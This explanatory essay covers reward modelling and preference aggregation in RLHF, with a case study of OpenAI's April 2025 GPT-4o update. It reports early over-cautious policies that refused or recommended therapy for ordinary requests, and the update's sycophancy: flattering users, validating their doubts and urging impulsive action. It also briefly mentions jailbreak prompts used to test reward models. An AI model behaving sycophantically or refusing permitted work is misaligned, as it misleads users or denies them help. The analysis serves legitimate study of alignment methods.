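Bai and colleagues mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Workers also marked how strongly they preferred a response, but the researchers used this only to drop the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. The first batch of data had about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. Later batches were almost entirely about helpfulness, which brought the totals to 118,000 for helpfulness (73%) and 44,000 for harmlessness.

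### One reward model for both

A reward model trained on only one kind of comparison did much worse than chance at predicting the other kind. The response that best serves a harmful request is usually also the most harmful one, so the two instructions often produce opposite rankings. Large reward models trained on a mixture of the two kinds did well on both. Bai and colleagues suggest that such a model may in effect classify the prompt first and then score the responses by the standard that fits it.

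The prompt often indicates which instruction applied. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, found that the helpfulness conversations tend to be about topics like cooking, history and holidays, while the harmlessness ones tend to involve slurs and crime. Bai and colleagues measured how far a prompt's internal vector lay from those of typical helpfulness prompts. By this measure, a random harmlessness prompt was more unusual than a random helpfulness prompt about 85% of the time, and about 94% of the time when the test also used ten harmful examples. So a reward model can usually infer the instruction when someone openly asks for something terrible, but this is harder when a harmful request looks like a routine writing task or an innocent question contains alarming words.

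Early in the project, many of the trained policies were far too cautious, recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues blame the way they collected the data. A bare "I can't answer that" gets a very good harmlessness score and is easy to learn, while being helpful takes skill. And because workers always continued from the more harmful response, conversations grew steadily more harmful, and the data rarely showed an excellent reply to a harmful request. Such a reply might explain why the request is harmful and try to talk the person out of it, which the researchers called "hostage negotiation". They partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. This made the policies less cautious, but nobody specified how much caution a given request deserves.

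Chehbouni and colleagues read about 4,200 of the responses that had won harmlessness comparisons. Only 11.8% refused for safety reasons or explained what was wrong with the request. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model had failed, for instance by producing nonsense or repeating the question. The remaining 43.7% were harmful and had won because the alternative was worse. A reward model learns to favor responses like the winners in all three groups.

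### Ranking by average wins

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a comparison but isn't given to the reward model. The instruction given to the worker is hidden context in Anthropic's data, because the reward model receives only the conversation and the two responses. The annotator's identity and the day of the week could also be hidden context.

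Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to such data scores the responses to a prompt in the order of their Borda counts. A response's Borda count is its average rate of winning against the other responses, named after a voting rule that ranks candidates in this way. The theorem assumes a finite set of responses, unlimited data in which every pair is equally common, and scores that can take any value, with no neural network tying one response's score to another's.

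The proof is short. At the best fit, no small change to any single score can reduce the loss. For a response a, that condition works out as

Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ P(a over c),

where both sums run over all the other responses c. The left side is the number of wins that the scores predict for a, and the right side is the number it actually gets, counting one contest per opponent. Now suppose that a wins more often than b overall but doesn't have a higher score. The formula then predicts at least as many wins for b as for a, both against the opponents they share and in their own contest. Since predicted and actual totals are equal, b must actually win at least as often as a, which contradicts the starting point. The theorem also allows a small penalty on large scores, which keeps them finite and doesn't affect the argument.

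If hidden context shifts each response's utility by an independent random amount from the same well-behaved distribution, the fitted ranking still matches the order of average utilities. An instruction to prefer harmless responses breaks this condition because it lowers the utility of a full answer and raises the utility of a refusal at the same time. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone, no matter how many comparisons it has.

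### How a spare refusal changes the winner

Suppose a user makes a harmful request and there are three possible responses: A answers it in full, S refuses but offers safe help, and R is a bare refusal. Annotators judging helpfulness rank them A, S, R, while those judging harmlessness rank them S, R, A. Let p be the share of labels given for helpfulness.

A beats each of the others only under the helpfulness instruction, so its average win probability is p. S always beats R and beats A with probability 1 − p, so its average is (2 − p)/2. R never beats S and beats A with probability 1 − p, so its average is (1 − p)/2.

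| Response | Borda count | At p = 0.6 | At p = 0.73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, full answer | p | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| S, refusal with safe help | (2 − p)/2 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| R, bare refusal | (1 − p)/2 | 0.20 | 0.14 |

The reward model scores A above S once p exceeds 2/3. When p is between 1/2 and 2/3, A wins most of its labelled comparisons with S, but the model still scores S highest because S beats R under both instructions.

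If the model produces a second bare refusal, worded differently but no better or worse than R, S gains another opponent that it always beats. The Borda count of S becomes (3 − p)/3 while A's stays at p, so A scores higher only if p exceeds 3/4. With k bare refusals, the threshold is (k + 1)/(k + 2). Duplicating the full answer instead lowers the threshold, to 5/8 with two copies of A, one S and one R.

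These shifts can change which response the trained model favors. At p = 0.73, fitting the three responses gives A a lead of 0.31 over S. If A and S start out equally likely and β = 0.1, the best policy makes A about 22 times as likely as S. With the second refusal in the data, S leads by 0.11 and becomes about three times as likely as A, even though the labels comparing A with S are unchanged. Whether the model answers the request depends on how many annotators worked on each task and how many near-identical refusals the model happened to generate.

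I chose 0.73 because it is the helpfulness share in Anthropic's data, but the example doesn't predict what a reward model will learn from that data.

Most of those helpfulness labels concern recipes and similar topics, so the share is much lower among openly harmful requests. The candidates are also less distinct in practice. Most prompts have only two responses, and the reward model has to generalise across similar responses to different prompts.

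### Irrelevant alternatives

Voting theorists have long known that the Borda count lets a third option decide between two others. This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires a group's ranking of A and S to depend only on how its members rank A against S. Luce's principle from the first section has the same name but concerns the odds of choosing one option over another from menus of different sizes. Violating Luce's principle causes a separate problem, which *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) examines.

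Suppose 60% of people like one kind of message and 40% like another, and annotators pick their favourite from two messages of the popular kind and one of the other. If the 60% split their choices evenly, the three messages get 30%, 30% and 40% of the choices. Fitting Luce's formula to these choices gives the less popular kind a score ln(4/3), or 0.29, higher than the popular kind. If annotators had compared one message of each kind, the popular kind would have scored 0.41 higher.

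Xu and colleagues reproduced this with a real reward model and a single question, whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. They used GPT-4 to simulate the annotators, and it chose replies written by GPT-4 over shorter ones by GPT-3.5 about 70% of the time. When each training example had one reply from each model, the reward model predicted about 70% of test choices correctly. When each example had three GPT-4 replies and one from GPT-3.5, its accuracy fell below 50% because the three similar replies split the majority's choices.

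Ordinary RLHF and DPO largely avoid this failure because they use pairs of responses. Splitting a longer ranking into pairs, as InstructGPT did, also avoids it. Using pairs doesn't prevent the Borda problem, though, since every comparison in the example with the spare refusal was between two responses.

### Scores with a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each response a range of scores. In one version, the range is a normal distribution with mean μ and spread s, and the chance that A beats B is

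Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. This is close to Thurstone's model, except that the spread can differ from one response to the next. Another version learns a probability for each of a fixed list of scores. Both treat the two responses' scores as independent draws, although a single instruction governs both responses in a comparison.

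A wide spread suggests that something outside the text affects how people judge a response. To measure this for a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between responses and how much from the spread within each one. In the version with normal distributions, differences between responses accounted for 89% of the variation in the helpfulness data, 77% in the harmlessness data and only 53% in the two combined. The method detected the conflict from the choices alone, without access to the instructions. However, it can't identify the cause, because disagreement between people would look much the same.

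The spread can also make a reward model more cautious. Suppose A has a mean of 1 and a spread of 1.5, while S has a mean of 0.8 and a spread of 0.3. A has the higher average, but at the 1% point of each distribution A scores −2.5 and S scores 0.1. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this rule on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into a harmful answer. One asked for a Wikipedia article on the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. Each prompt came with one safe and one harmful response:

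| Training data and scoring rule | Harmful response scored higher | Correct on helpfulness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only, single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, average of the listed scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, 1% point of the listed scores | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning a distribution didn't help by itself, since ranking by its average favoured the harmful response more often than a single score did. The improvement came from judging each response by its worst plausible score, which in effect gives the stricter instruction priority. That is sensible for stop signs, but it would also penalise a response that annotators disagreed about only because of its tone. The test covers how reward models rank existing responses, and Siththaranjan and colleagues didn't train a policy on the new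 scores.

### Auditing the trade-off

In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) examined what an open reward model rewarded before and after it was trained on Anthropic's 160,800 public comparisons. They had GPT-4 label every response for 19 features, two of them intended (helpfulness and harmlessness) and 17 unintended, such as eloquence and positive tone. They then estimated how much each feature added to the reward score when the others stayed the same.

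Before this training, a harmless response scored 0.85 points lower than a harmful one. Afterwards it scored 2.09 points higher, the largest effect of any feature, even though most of the comparisons were about helpfulness. A value's share of the labels therefore doesn't directly determine how much weight a reward model gives it. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81.

After training, the reward model still scored the response that people had rejected higher in 26% of pairs, including 8% that it had ranked correctly before. Revel and colleagues call this "alignment resistance", but much of it may be noise in the labels. GPT-4 found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness between the two responses in 73% of pairs, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. Where the reward model's ranking differed from people's both before and after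 training, GPT-4's judgment matched people's in only 34% of cases.

Revel and colleagues needed a rule for combining two features, helpfulness and harmlessness, into one verdict when they conflict. They write that they put helpfulness first, but in their example, the preferred response is the less helpful and less harmful one. Even people auditing this trade-off have to choose which feature to put first, and they can easily lose track of which one they chose.

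UltraFeedback, the public dataset from the DPO experiments, reflects a similar choice. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) explains that GPT-4 scored four responses to each of 64,000 prompts on criteria such as helpfulness and honesty. Safety is not among the four criteria. The version developers commonly use for DPO keeps the highest-scoring response as the winner and a random one of the other three as the loser.

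In 2026, *Helpful or Safe?* re-scored 500 of these pairs with other reward models. Two general-purpose models matched the recorded winner in 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs. One of them, ArmoRM, is a multi-objective reward model, which scores several qualities separately and then combines them. Its safety score alone matched the recorded winner in only 45.2% of pairs.

The paper concludes that the labels contain a particular compromise between helpfulness and safety. The evidence that the two conflict is weak, because with 500 pairs the margin of error for the agreement rate runs from about 41% to just under 50%. If most of the prompts raise no safety question, a safety score would order their responses more or less at random and agree with the labels about half the time. Either way, the result shows that the recorded winners are a poor guide to safety.

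### Separate scores and the choice of weights

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had annotators mark each response as safe or unsafe, checking 14 categories of harm, and then rank each pair of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer can rank higher for helpfulness and a refusal higher for harmlessness, and the dataset keeps both rankings. In Anthropic's data, each pair has only one of these rankings.

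Dai and colleagues fitted a reward model to the helpfulness rankings and a cost model to the harmlessness rankings. Higher cost scores mean more harm. They also used the safe and unsafe marks in an added term in the cost model's loss, which pushes the scores of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below. The cost model's scores can therefore show that both responses in a pair are harmful, which Anthropic's comparisons could not.

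Training then maximises the policy's average reward while keeping its average cost below a limit. In practice, it maximises reward − λ × cost, raising λ when the average cost is above the limit and lowering it when the cost is within it. Human evaluators found Alpaca-7B, a small open model, both more helpful and more harmless after three rounds of this training. Dai and colleagues also report a better balance between the two than with a fixed λ.

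The average cost can meet a limit even when a few responses are very harmful. If 95% of responses have a cost of −1 and 5% have a cost of 10, the average is −0.45, which satisfies a limit of zero. Dai and colleagues wanted every response to meet the limit but found that too hard to enforce with reinforcement learning. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes later methods that require high confidence that the limit holds, or that constrain the whole distribution of costs. Its own method doesn't change the model's weights and instead balances reward against cost while the model is writing.

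Separate scores solve the problem of the spare refusal. Suppose A has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, while S has a reward of 1 and a cost of −2. S scores higher than A whenever λ, the weight on cost, is above 0.5. Adding another bare refusal doesn't change that threshold, as long as the Bradley–Terry model holds within each set of rankings. Developers can also see and debate λ or the cost limit, and change it without hiring new annotators.

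They still have to choose it, and no setting is neutral. If annotators agree more often about helpfulness than about harm, gaps in reward will be wider than gaps in cost, and a λ of 1 will favour helpfulness. A limit on cost avoids setting an exchange rate directly, but someone still has to pick the limit, and some values may have no acceptable exchange rate.

Decisions of this kind can look like routine data cleaning. *MAPES* (2026) assigns each UltraFeedback pair to the value on which the winning response leads by the most. It breaks ties in favor of helpfulness, then honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. This puts 14,169 pairs under helpfulness and 5,749 under truthfulness. The procedure then cuts all four groups to the same size, whether or not the values matter equally.

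Each separate score can also combine several concerns. Dai and colleagues combine 14 categories of harm into one cost. In Anthropic's harmlessness data, Chehbouni and colleagues found prompts about violent crime alongside one that asked what the model would write in alphabet soup, and every comparison counted equally. A cost model fitted to such data assigns relative weights to a breach of privacy and a racist joke, and the mix of comparisons will influence those weights, as it influenced the choice between A and S.

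## People who disagree, and preferences of different strength

Annotators following the same instruction can still want different things, and some may care far more than others. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. Its developers ask users which content they prefer, and some of that content is about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and would rather read something else, so RLHF trains the chatbot to mention the grant less. The majority gains slightly, while poorer students lose information they need to work out how to afford college.

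In an invented example, 80% of users value the other content at 0.6 and the grant information at 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. The remaining 20% value the other content at 0 and the grant information at 1. The grant information has the higher average value, 0.60 compared with 0.48. Yet if all users choose what they value more, the other content wins 80% of comparisons, and training then amplifies that majority.

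Real choices are noisier than that. Suppose each user follows the Bradley–Terry formula with their own utilities, and prefers an option worth u to one worth v with probability σ(κ(u − v)). The number κ measures how sharply choices follow utilities:

| Sharpness κ | Richer users who pick the other content | Poorer users who pick it | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 27% | 47% |
| 5 | 62% | 1% | 50% |
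| 10 | 73% | 0% | 58% |
| No noise | 100% | 0% | 80% |

At κ = 1, the grant information wins, as it should if the aim is the highest average utility. The logistic curve is nearly straight over this range, so the poorer users' preference, which is ten times as strong as the other users', moves their choices about nine times as far from 50:50. At κ = 10, it moves them only about twice as far, because a probability can't exceed 100%. Noisy choices therefore carry information about how strong preferences are, and much of that information is lost when choices become less noisy.

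Developers usually try to reduce noise. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), many take the majority vote on each pair and discard the split, which would turn 58% into 100% in the example. But adding noise is not an attractive alternative, because at κ = 1 more than a quarter of the students who badly need the grant information would click on the content that is worthless to them.

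### Distortion

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility a training method can lose in this way. They divide the highest average utility any permitted policy could reach by the average utility of the policy the method produces. The method's distortion is the largest value of this ratio over all possible populations, so a perfect method has a distortion of 1. In the admissions example, a policy that always shows the other content has a ratio of 0.60/0.48, or 1.25.

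If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion of 1. In one example with κ = 10, 4.76% of people value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while everyone else values the special response at 0 and each of the others at 0.01. The few strong preferences balance the many weak ones, and every pair of responses splits 50:50. The special response has five times the average utility of any other, but the comparisons don't distinguish it, so with many responses to choose from, a method could find it only by luck.

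Gölz and colleagues prove that this unavoidable distortion is κ/2 × (1 + e^(−κ)) / (1 − e^(−κ)). It equals 1.08 at κ = 1 and 5.0 at κ = 10, and for large κ it is close to κ/2. They compare it with what particular methods achieve, given unlimited comparisons:

| Method | No KL limit | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | at least about κ/2 | at least about κ/2 |
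| Nash learning from human feedback | about κ/2 | about κ/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | between about κ and κ²/4 | at least exponential in κ, and unbounded for some ways of choosing pairs |

A small example shows how a KL limit can badly hurt RLHF. Let κ be 10. Of every 1,000 people, 999 value response A at 0.1, B at 0 and C at 1, while one person values B at 1 and the others at 0. A's average utility is then about 0.1 and B's is 0.001. Suppose almost all comparisons set A or B against C. B wins 0.10% of its comparisons with C, mostly because of the one person who prefers it, while A wins only 0.06%. The reward model therefore scores B above A. If the reference policy writes A and B equally often and C almost never, the KL limit prevents the policy from writing C often but lets it move freely between A and B. RLHF moves it to B, which has a hundredth of A's average utility.

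The case depends on annotators mostly judging a response that the reference policy almost never writes. When the compared responses come from the reference policy itself, which is closer to how InstructGPT's developers worked, Gölz and colleagues know that distortion can reach about κ, but not how much worse it can get.

Public leaderboards have the same weakness. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to visitors' votes, so for large κ its top-ranked model could be about κ times less useful to the average visitor than another model on the list.

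### Nash learning as a game

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses to a prompt and predicts how often people would choose the first. The preference model doesn't need to score each response separately, so it can represent cycles (A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A), or a response that does well against one alternative and badly against another.

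Training then becomes a game between two policies. Each writes a response to the same prompt, and each receives its probability of winning the comparison as its payoff. The method looks for the policy π that solves

max over π, min over π′, of P(π beats π′).

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. Both players have the same policies available, so the equilibrium policy wins at least half of its contests against any other permitted policy.

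RLHF and Nash learning can give different results when preferences form a cycle. Suppose three groups of people judge three responses, and each group has only one firm preference. The first group, 30% of the population, prefers response 2 to response 1. The second (35%) prefers 1 to 3, and the third (35%) prefers 3 to 2. People with no preference between two responses choose at random, so 2 beats 1 in 65% of comparisons, while 1 beats 3 and 3 beats 2 in 67.5%. Response 1 has the highest average win rate, 51.25%, so RLHF without a KL penalty would always give it. Nash learning would give response 1 in 35% of cases, response 2 in 35%, and response 3 in 30%.

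If the first group grew to 36% and the others shrank to 32% each, RLHF would switch entirely to response 2. Nash learning would only adjust its mixture to 32%, 32% and 36%. Munos and colleagues think the mixture better reflects a divided population. For a single user, however, a mixture means getting the preferred answer by chance.

The bound of about κ/2 has a short proof. If u and v are one person's utilities for two responses, then

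σ(κ(u − v)) − 1/2 ≤ κ(u/4 − ℓv), where ℓ = (σ(κ) − 1/2)/κ.

Let u be the utility of a response from the Nash policy, and v the utility of a response from the policy with the highest average utility. The Nash policy wins at least half of these contests, so the left side, averaged over people and responses, is at least zero. The average of the right side must also be at least zero, so the Nash policy's average utility is at least 4ℓ times the best possible. For large κ, 4ℓ is about 2/κ.

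This guarantee limits the damage in the worst case, but Nash learning doesn't change the result in the admissions example. With only two options, the equilibrium is to always choose the one that wins most comparisons, so at κ = 10 and without a KL limit, the chatbot would still never mention the grant.

Munos and colleagues trained the policy against a blend of itself and the reference policy, with the preference model's predictions as the reward. They tested the method on summaries judged by PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model. The best version won 59.8% of contests against an RLHF baseline, while a version trained only against the fixed reference policy won 14.8%. Munos and colleagues caution that the quality of the preference and reward models also affects the result, so the test doesn't establish that Nash learning is better. Nash learning is also harder to run than RLHF because, as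 *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) points out, it requires solving a problem with two opposing sides, while RLHF has only one objective.

### Axioms for combining preferences

Average utility is one standard for judging how a method combines preferences. Voting theorists also use axioms, conditions that any reasonable count should satisfy. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, apply two of them to reward models:

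- Pareto optimality: if everyone prefers one response to another, it gets the higher score.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if one ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model can represent that ranking, the scores follow it.

If each response can have any score, Bradley–Terry scores rank responses in the same order as the Borda count and satisfy Pareto optimality. But a real reward model computes scores from features of the text. Ge and colleagues assume the score is a weighted sum of known features, and prove that Bradley–Terry fits then violate both axioms for some populations.

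A simplified version of their construction has four responses with two features each. For 60% of people, the features have weights of 1 and 3, and for the other 40% the weights are −1 and 0. Everyone ranks the responses without error, and the developer fits a single pair of weights to all the resulting comparisons:

| Response | Features | Utility for the 60% | Utility for the 40% | Fitted score |
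|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1 | 5 | −2 | 0.50 |
| B | 1, 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.32 |
| C | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −0.01, 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.01 | −0.001 |

Everyone prefers D to C, but D gets the lower score. The comparisons that involve A or B largely determine the fitted weights, about 0.19 and 0.13. C and D have such similar features that their comparison hardly affects the weights. The fitted ranking also differs from the majority's, which is A, B, D, C.

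This particular mistake would do little harm, since C and D are nearly the same. Ge and colleagues describe their results as theoretical and did not aim to outperform RLHF. Majority consistency is also a debatable goal, because in the admissions example it requires the chatbot to favour the other content, which gives the lower average utility.

Their alternative counts how many rivals each response beats by majority vote, as in Copeland's voting rule. From the responses that the reward model can rank first, it picks the one with the highest count, then fills each later place the same way. It never reverses a unanimous preference, and it satisfies both axioms.

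Later work makes such rules easier to use in training. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents a method that violates the two axioms less often than a Bradley–Terry fit does. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) constructs smooth losses that approximate Copeland's rule and Kemeny's rule, which picks the ranking that disagrees with the fewest votes. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) reports that a suitable reweighting of the Bradley–Terry loss can also make scores robust to near-duplicates, which would address the previous section's problem with spare refusals. Developers can therefore choose a voting rule by choosing a loss, and different rules settle disagreements differently.

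### Reasons to misreport

An annotator who understands how the scores depend on the comparisons may get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count is known for this weakness and reward models inherit it.

Suppose 55% of annotators prefer response O to response G, 45% prefer G to O, and everyone ranks a useless response J last. O beats G 55% of the time and J every time, so its average win rate is 77.5%. G's average is 72.5%, so O gets the higher score. Now suppose some of G's supporters falsely claim to prefer J to O. If a little over 10% of all annotators do this, O's average falls below 72.5% and G gets the higher score, even though everyone reports truthfully on O and G and the majority still prefers O.

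Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, consider strategic voting less pressing when there are very many possible responses and the result is a scoring rule, not a single winner. A paid annotator who sees a few random pairs has little to gain from misreporting their preferences, though an organised group that supplies many of the comparisons on one topic would have more to gain.

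One defence is the Median-of-MLEs, a learner that fits a separate set of weights to each annotator and takes the median. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes it as approximately strategyproof, meaning that an annotator gains little by lying. Extreme reports can barely move the median, even when they reflect sincere strong preferences. In the admissions example, the median user prefers the other content by 0.1, and still would if the grant information were worth a hundred times as much to the poorer students.

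### Asking how much

Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that developers need cardinal feedback, which records how much better a response is, as well as ordinal feedback, which records only which response is better. Their argument applies even when only one person's preferences count. Suppose one model corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and another improves the style of the answers to two other prompts. The second model wins two of the three comparisons. If the correction is worth 100 and each style improvement is worth 0.2, the first model is far better, but the three labels don't contain that information.

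Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method using only ordinal labels can always find the preferred model. Two people could agree about every pair of responses, and so produce identical data, but disagree about which prompts matter most. Any method would then give both people the same model, which would be wrong for one of them.

To collect cardinal feedback, they asked annotators how much they would pay to replace one response with another. Five annotators supplied more than 25,000 such judgments and said that each took roughly 6–10% longer than a simple choice. Whitfill and Slocum then changed DPO's loss for a comparison to

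(r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l) − w)²,

where r̂ is the implicit reward and w is the amount the annotator would pay, rescaled to make annotators comparable. It resembles IPO's loss, except that each comparison has its own target. They call the method cardinal DPO:

| Measure | DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Produces the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
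| The same, where the difference is one of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the benchmark Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Cardinal DPO was right about as often as DPO, but it was right more often in the cases that annotators cared about and less often on style. In a simpler test, annotators judged two models that differed on only three prompts and then said which model they preferred overall. Cardinal DPO favoured the model they preferred in 90% of cases, and DPO did so in 83%.

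Money is an awkward unit for the admissions example because a student who needs a grant may be able to pay very little to learn about it. Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's amounts by that annotator's typical spread, which removes much of this effect but also removes real differences in how much people care overall. And since nobody actually paid, annotators could name any amount, which gives a strategic annotator more room to exaggerate than a simple choice does.

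Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, find a similar loss of information when prompts take the place of voters. They assume that a model cannot choose the ideal strategy for every single prompt and has to use the same strategy for many of them. Consider three strategies on three questions, with numbers chosen to fit an example of theirs:

| Strategy | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
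|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Careful | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Unusual | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The careful strategy has the highest total, 2.7 against 2 for the direct one. But the direct strategy beats it on two of the three questions and has the highest Borda count, so RLHF would choose the direct strategy. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is why preference training tends to discourage models from checking and revising their reasoning. They gave Gemini 2.0 Pro, in place of an annotator, two correct answers to each of 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, one with backtracking and one without. It preferred the answer without backtracking in a large majority of cases.

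Their proofs allow unlimited, error-free comparisons. Noise would help only if developers knew how it relates to the strength of preferences. Zhao and colleagues show that the trained model can still be far from the best one if the odds of a choice equal the ratio of the two utilities instead of depending on their difference. They consider a small amount of cardinal data the most promising remedy. With m strategies, on the order of (log m)² numerical judgments are enough to keep distortion below a fixed limit.

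### Whose comparisons, and how many models

The disagreements in these examples are invented, but two large surveys have measured real ones. PRISM, published in 2024, gathered feedback from 1,500 people born in 75 countries, whereas InstructGPT relied on a few dozen contractors. The PRISM participants talked with 21 language models and rated the responses on a numerical scale. PRISM found that the choice of participants affects which models appear best.

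Community Alignment, a 2025 project led by researchers at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, Brazil, France, Italy and India. Their preferences varied much more than the responses of 21 leading models did. Two responses from the same model often take the same approach, so an annotator who wants a different one cannot express that preference by choosing between them. The project therefore prompted a model to write deliberately different responses and collected almost 200,000 comparisons. In the admissions example, pairs in which neither response mentions the grant would not show that anyone wants to hear about it.

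Voting theory offers rules for settling such disagreements, but Dai and Fleisig object that its theorems assume conditions that RLHF doesn't meet. An election has a fixed list of candidates and a fixed set of voters, who in theory rank every candidate. In RLHF, the possible prompts and responses are endless, each annotator sees only a few of them, and the annotators may not represent the users. A reward model also has to score responses that nobody has judged, rather than pick a winner.

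Dai and Fleisig keep voting theory but restate several of its axioms to cover unseen responses and the population the annotators come from. Their version of unanimity applies only when everyone prefers one response by more than some margin. With a margin of 0.01, the mistake about C and D would no longer count as a violation. Halpern and colleagues warn that a reward model can satisfy an axiom while the policy trained on it doesn't, because training can turn a small gap in scores into a large difference in behaviour.

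Personalised rewards avoid some of these compromises. If the admissions chatbot could identify students from poorer families, it could show the grant information only to them, and average utility would rise to 0.68, higher than any single policy for everyone can reach. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend Nash learning to users who belong to several overlapping groups. Given enough data, their method uses one comparison per user to learn a policy that meets the κ/2 limit within every group at once. They tested it on comparisons simulated from people's ratings of four coffees. Distortion in the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning.

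Another proposal, MaxMin-RLHF, keeps a single policy but fits separate rewards to different groups and maximises the average reward of whichever group does worst. In the admissions example, if the chatbot always shows the grant information, the poorer students get 1 and the richer ones get 0.5, so the richer students are the worse-off group. The method would therefore show the grant information only 55% of the time, which gives both groups about 0.55 and lowers the overall average from 0.60 to about 0.55.

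Developers could also change the question. The richer students say what they would like to read themselves, and they lose only 0.1 if they get the grant information instead. If developers asked them what the chatbot should tell applicants in general, many might choose the grant information, and then even a simple majority vote would keep it.

Developers could also train several models and let users choose between them. This works well for differences in taste, such as formal or chatty replies, but badly for the Pell Grant, because a student who has never heard of the grant has no reason to pick the model that mentions it.

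## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: agreement rewarded as quality

ChatGPT users can rate a response thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In April 2025, OpenAI used these ratings as a training reward for an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic, endorsing what users believed or wanted to hear at the cost of accuracy or sound judgment. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, describes a model that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

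### The new reward signal

OpenAI trains such updates with several reward signals at once. According to OpenAI, these cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The relative weights of the signals shape how the model behaves. The April update made several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. It added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as another reward signal.

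A click of this kind rates one response on its own, so it isn't a comparison in the sense used so far. The person who clicks also wrote the prompt. Someone who shares their own short story, for example, has a stake in whether it is any good, unlike an annotator who compares two replies to it.

OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they may have tipped the balance towards sycophancy. It believes the combined changes weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The clicks likely amplified the shift, since user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable responses. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it did so broadly. The account gives no weights or measurements, so outsiders can't tell how much the clicks contributed.

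Changes that look harmless one at a time can together produce flattery, as an invented example shows. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.5 points above a flattering one, and each of three changes moves the total 0.2 points towards flattery. The candid answer still leads by 0.3 after any one change, but trails by 0.1 after all three. If the two answers start out equally likely and β = 0.1, the best policy gives the candid answer 95% of the time after one change and 27% after all three.

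### Good test results and uneasy testers

Before launch, the update did well on OpenAI's fixed sets of test prompts and in A/B tests, which give a new model to a small number of users and track how they respond. Some staff who tried the model by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy. People at OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but none of the pre-launch evaluations measured it.

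The A/B tests weren't much of an independent check. They measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between two responses shown side by side, and how much people use the model. A model trained partly on such clicks will tend to do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its answers have improved.

OpenAI weighed these results against the testers' unease and launched the update because users had responded well. It now says this was "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company could see the model wasn't behaving as it should, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to treat problems with a model's behaviour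 as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good.

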